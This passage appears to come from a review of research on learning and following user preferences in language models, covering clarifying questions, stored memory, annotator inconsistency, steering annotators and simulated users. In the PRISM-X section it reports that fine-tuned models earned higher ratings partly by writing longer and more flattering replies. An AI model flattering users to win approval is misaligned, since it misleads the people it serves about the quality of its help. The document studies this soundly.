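where $\ell_0$ is the loss of plan $x$ if the fact doesn't hold and $\ell_1$ the loss if it does. This is the worst-case loss of the safest plan. Unlike the value of information above, it ignores how likely the fact is.

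A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so $\Delta$ is 0. Other facts matter only in combination. In a transport task, a 25-minute limit on rides changes nothing by itself but has a $\Delta$ of 0.14 once the other facts are known. A system that evaluates each question separately could overlook this limit.

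Tang and colleagues paired facts that affect the best plan with similar facts that don't. For example, one vehicle's return time may change the best routes, while another's makes no difference. The three models that regularly asked questions discovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones, so they were only slightly better at finding the relevant ones. This advantage disappeared on most of the largest tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions on those tasks but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

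| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told everything | Loss of first plan when it must ask | Loss after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

GPT-6.1 Sol could solve nearly all the tasks when it had the facts, so most of its shortfall came from not obtaining them. The last column is a poor measure of asking, because a model can learn from a rejected plan that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash improved considerably after rejections even though it hardly asked anything.

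### Do they use the answers?

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested whether models can discover how a user wants something explained and then adapt to it. They combined questions from ten existing benchmarks with simulated users, each with hidden preferences about features such as technical language or empathy. Each preference has a weight for its importance. A model can ask questions for up to five turns, and the user answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. Another language model then grades the reply on each feature, and the weighted grades give a score $S$. To compare models, Li and colleagues normalised it:

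$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{after asking}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{told everything}} - S_{\text{generic}}}.$$

On this scale, a medication assistant that follows answers 90% of the time would score 69, and one that follows them 60% of the time would score −26.

Across 21 models and ten benchmarks, 29% of the scores were negative, meaning that the model's generic reply suited the user better. The highest score was about 40. The models asked about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions, asking more made replies on mathematics and science tasks fit the user's preferences worse. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and human annotators agreed only moderately on which features were relevant to a task.

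Using preferences also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of questions correctly without information about the user and 61.8% with the full list of preferences. Neither case involved a conversation, so the drop must come from trying to satisfy the preferences while solving the problem.

*BayesBench* (2026) separates learning about a user from using that knowledge. Models saw a user's film ratings one after another. Larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but they still struggled to use this to accurately predict the user's ratings for other films.

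### Personal agents and stored preferences

An assistant that remembers its user doesn't need to ask the same question every time, but it still has to follow what it remembers. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) studied this with an agent that sends messages and makes payments in simulated apps. The model stayed fixed (Claude Haiku 4.5) while the researchers changed its harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and actions. The table shows how often the agent violated a preference when the harness stated it in the prompt, checked actions and rejected violations, or calculated the right action itself.

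| Preference | Stated in the prompt | Checker rejects violations | Harness computes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| End texts with the user's first name | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| Use a set format for payment notes | 7% | not reported | not reported |
| Add a checksum based on the number of characters | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Pay with the user's usual card | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| Keep a running total of payments to a person | 44% | 0% | 0% |

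When given no information, the agent always violated the first two preferences, and stating them was almost enough to prevent this. The other three require calculation or knowledge of past behaviour. Replacing the stated preference with information from the user's history helped the agent identify the usual card and halved violations for the running total to 22%, but it didn't reliably prevent violations of all three. An external check helped even though it never supplied the right answer. Gan and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, so a stronger one might need less help with the calculations.

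A longer memory was not always better. In a separate test with eight preferences, violations fell from about 77% with no memory to 20% with ten stored statements, then rose to 25–27% with 20 to 150 statements, although every statement was relevant. Gan and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that a fixed amount of feedback provides less evidence for each statement as memory grows. However, their longer memories reused statements from a fixed pool, so thinner evidence can't fully explain the rise. The model may have had more trouble following a long list.

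Agents could also update their own memory or checks after the user complained. After 24 interactions, agents using the best methods still violated preferences about 48% of the time, compared with 7% when the prompt stated every preference. In some complaints, the user said what was wrong but not what they wanted, so part of this gap reflects missing information.

### Preferences applied in the wrong place

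An agent can also follow a stored preference in situations it wasn't meant for. Suppose a user once asked for recipes without warnings and now asks about the painkiller. The memory is accurate, but the earlier request didn't cover medicines. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern audio, and the assistant may then recommend fast tracks.

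*BenchPreS* (2026) measured this error by pairing ten user profiles, each containing about 150 facts and preferences, with contexts where only some of the preferences were appropriate. The worst model misapplied more than 86% of the preferences it should have ignored. Models that followed appropriate preferences more often also tended to follow inappropriate ones more often, which suggests that they used memory more or less everywhere instead of judging when it applied. The models Lu and colleagues tested showed the same tendency when they wrote their own replies.

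A stored fact can also go out of date. Suppose a record shows that a user takes no other medication, but there is a 10% chance that this has changed. The plain answer is still the better guess, since 10% is below 1/6, but checking with the user is worth up to $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. If the record shows that the user does take medication, with the same chance of being out of date, checking is worth only $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. An assistant should therefore recheck the first record more readily, even though both are equally reliable.

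It is harder to calculate when a preference about style or taste should carry over to a new request. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead trains a reward model on users' choices between replies that draw on their stored information in different ways. The model learns whether and how memory should influence a reply.

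## Do results from simulated preferences hold for real people?

The users in most of these experiments are formulas, so the experimenter knows the right behaviour. With real people, the context may be unrecorded or change from day to day, and a person may have no settled preference on some questions.

In the medication example, the plain answer won 70% of comparisons because 70% of users wanted it and 30% wanted the warning. But it would also win 70% if 40% of users wanted it and the other 60% picked at random because they had no preference, since $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. In that population nobody wants the warning, and a model trained to infer which users do would be fitting noise. Asking everyone a second time separates the two cases. If users with a preference choose without error, nobody in the first population changes their answer, but 30% of the second population do.

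### Asking the same question again

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) repeated questions in this way for moral judgements. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over as much as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features randomly reshuffled so that people would not recognise them.

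Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they deviated from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Even 20% is quite high on this measure. Someone who answered by coin toss would depart from their most common answer only 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten presentations, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one.

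Keswani and colleagues tested several explanations and found that people's choices were less stable when the options were close according to their own estimated priorities, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. They conclude that the changes are more than random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more changes on close comparisons, even for a person whose values never change. Such a person picks the less preferred option 6% of the time with a utility gap of 2.75, and 20% of the time with a gap of 1.4.

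Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence that preferences changed. Models fitted separately to the same participant's answers in different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them or simply been tired. A system should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second, but the choices alone don't show which case applies.

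Instability also made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random variation in a person's answers. But for the least stable group, models trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. This pattern was clear in three of four tests and suggests that the preferences themselves were changing over time. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, so doctors deciding for real patients might have more stable preferences.

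### Answers made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotations express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four kinds:

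- A **genuine preference** stays fairly stable over time and under rewording, and predicts what the person does. Developers can train on it.
- A **constructed preference** is a judgement that the person assembles while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such answers carry some information, but developers should ask a better question.
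- A **non-attitude** is an answer with no preference behind it. One annotator rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Developers should exclude such answers or give them less weight.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misreading the reply. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.

These examples come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from language models. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. From their reading of the content, they classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. The percentages cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are across PRISM.

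Ghafouri and colleagues report their most striking result on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which American annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful.

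Drawing only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone reversed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The description of the simulation doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. If the figure combines them, it overstates the effect of filtering, which reversed only the 17. The paper also states that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but this is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that.

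The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it can lead the filter to remove the more careful annotators. An annotator who judges each prompt on its details might give both low and high scores within every theme, which produces a ratio near 1. The filter would remove this annotator but keep one who gives every prompt about theft an 80 and every prompt about privacy a 20, which produces a ratio of 0. The result shows that harm labels depend on which annotators developers keep, but it doesn't show that the removed annotators had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

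More direct evidence comes from three pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts considered equivalent. The same person's ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one pair is debatable because it matches a question about finding an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them" with a request for detailed steps.

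Repeating questions also can't detect people who consistently interpret the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both would answer consistently. If they would still disagree after agreeing on what "helpful" means, developers should personalise the system. Otherwise, they should rewrite the instructions.

### Changing how people are asked

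Whether people read or hear an answer can also affect their ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who heard PRISM replies as audio rated them about 7 points higher than the original participants had. New raters who read the same replies gave almost the same ratings as the original participants.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) use such effects deliberately. They try to get people to choose according to the formula that the learning algorithm assumes, rather than looking for a formula that describes how people choose.

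The study compared two formulas for predicting preferences in a simple driving game, where each move loses 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and reaching the goal is worth 50. Suppose one path takes two steps away from the goal and collects a coin, for a total of −1, while another takes two steps directly towards the goal, for a total of −2. The usual formula compares these totals and predicts that people prefer the first path 73% of the time. The alternative compares each path's regret, which is the value lost through its decisions. The first path ends four steps further from the goal than the second, so its regret is 3 after counting the coin. This formula predicts that people prefer the first path only 5% of the time.

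The table shows whether each intervention moved people's choices significantly closer to the intended formula, compared with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the total or regret of each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the formula | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
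| Change only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

In the last row, the question "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Most interventions also improved the learned reward function, but training people to use totals made it worse, even though their choices fitted the formula better. Most groups were very small, and the statistical tests treated each label as a separate observation even though each person gave many labels. The effect of a new wording can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to steer people towards a third formula significantly shifted them towards the regret formula instead.

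Such interventions could change the preferences that developers are trying to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to influence how people express their preferences without altering what they value. In the game, this distinction is clear because the researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and could check the learned reward against them.

An annotator judging answers about a painkiller has no such rules. Asking the annotator which answer has better immediate outcomes might make them overlook a drug interaction that causes harm days later. The labels would then fit the formula better but reflect a different judgement. If people construct a preference while answering, there may be no earlier preference for the intervention to preserve.

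### Real users and their simulated twins

People's disagreement depends more on their demographics in some tasks than in others. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five datasets with demographic information. Agreement between annotators was similarly low for toxicity and for the safety of conversations (0.27 and 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). But demographics, especially age, helped much more in predicting the toxicity ratings than the safety ratings.

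Demographics are only a rough description of a person. In *PluriHarms*, methods that adapted to individual annotators predicted harm ratings significantly better than methods that predicted the consensus. Part of this gain could come from learning that some people give higher scores to everything, which wouldn't help predict which of two answers they prefer.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of personalised training. It brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and used the original PRISM ratings to fine-tune Llama 3.1 (8B) in two ways. One used ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short numerical representation of each participant. Without knowing which was which, the participants then talked to both models, the original Llama model, and a model whose prompt described them.

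On a 100-point scale, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the original and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the original, partly because it gave shorter answers. Training on pooled ratings produced about three quarters of the personalised model's gain, and personalisation added the remaining 1.5 points.

For simulated UltraFeedback users, by contrast, VPL raised accuracy by 25 percentage points. However, the two gains are in different units, and the UltraFeedback test kept only pairs on which the users disagreed. Real conversations also contain many things that most people like, such as specific advice. Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the topics they raise. Data per person is also limited, as *Drift* (2025) counts at most 50 instances from each PRISM user.

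Higher ratings don't necessarily mean people were better served. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57%, and both fine-tuned models wrote longer and more flattering replies than the models without this training. The personalised model still had an advantage over the original after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length.

The participants' general wishes seemed stable. When shown their own description of how an AI should behave, written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test than repeating a difficult choice, because people may simply endorse what they once wrote.

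Kirk and colleagues also created a simulated twin of each participant by giving GPT-4o that person's profile. In one version, the twin ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations first. For comparison, the researchers checked how well participants' ratings matched their rankings from the same part of the experiment.

| | Same favourite model as the participant's ranking | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
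|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Twin reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Twin holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |

Both versions recovered the broad order of the four models across all participants. But the twins that read the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalisation. The twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. These twins also raised a narrower range of topics than people did. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators use more advanced methods.

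Experiments on PRISM may not use the participants' own choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) takes profiles and prompts from PRISM, but uses preferences that GPT-4o generated by role-playing the participants. Success on that data shows that a method can learn GPT-4o's impression of the participants, which may differ from what they would choose.

### What a simulation can establish

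The best argument for simulated users is that they can show a method failing even when its assumptions hold. In the synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, every choice followed from known utilities, so tired or careless annotators cannot explain why the standard reward model missed the option with the highest average utility. One such case is enough to refute a claim that the method always works, and because the utilities are known, researchers can calculate exactly how much value it lost.

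The argument requires that the simulated users satisfy the method's assumptions. An experimenter can ensure this by generating their choices from a formula, but not by asking a language model to play a person. If a method fails on GPT-4o's choices, the cause may be GPT-4o's tendency to favour the first option.

Simulated users can also make a task harder than it would be with real people. For example, the version of DPO that trains only on unanimous labels relies on users' occasional errors to learn about conflict pairs, and simulated users whose choices come from a formula may not make those errors.

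Success in a simulation supports much weaker conclusions. A user's choice doesn't help the medication assistant if the choice is too unreliable to change what the assistant should do. A method tested only on reliable simulated users could therefore appear useful but not help real ones.

A simulation doesn't show how often a failure occurs in practice, because the experimenter decides how many conflict pairs to include. It also can't establish that real disagreement comes from stable types of user. To establish that, researchers need to know which answers came from the same person and ask that person some of the questions again.
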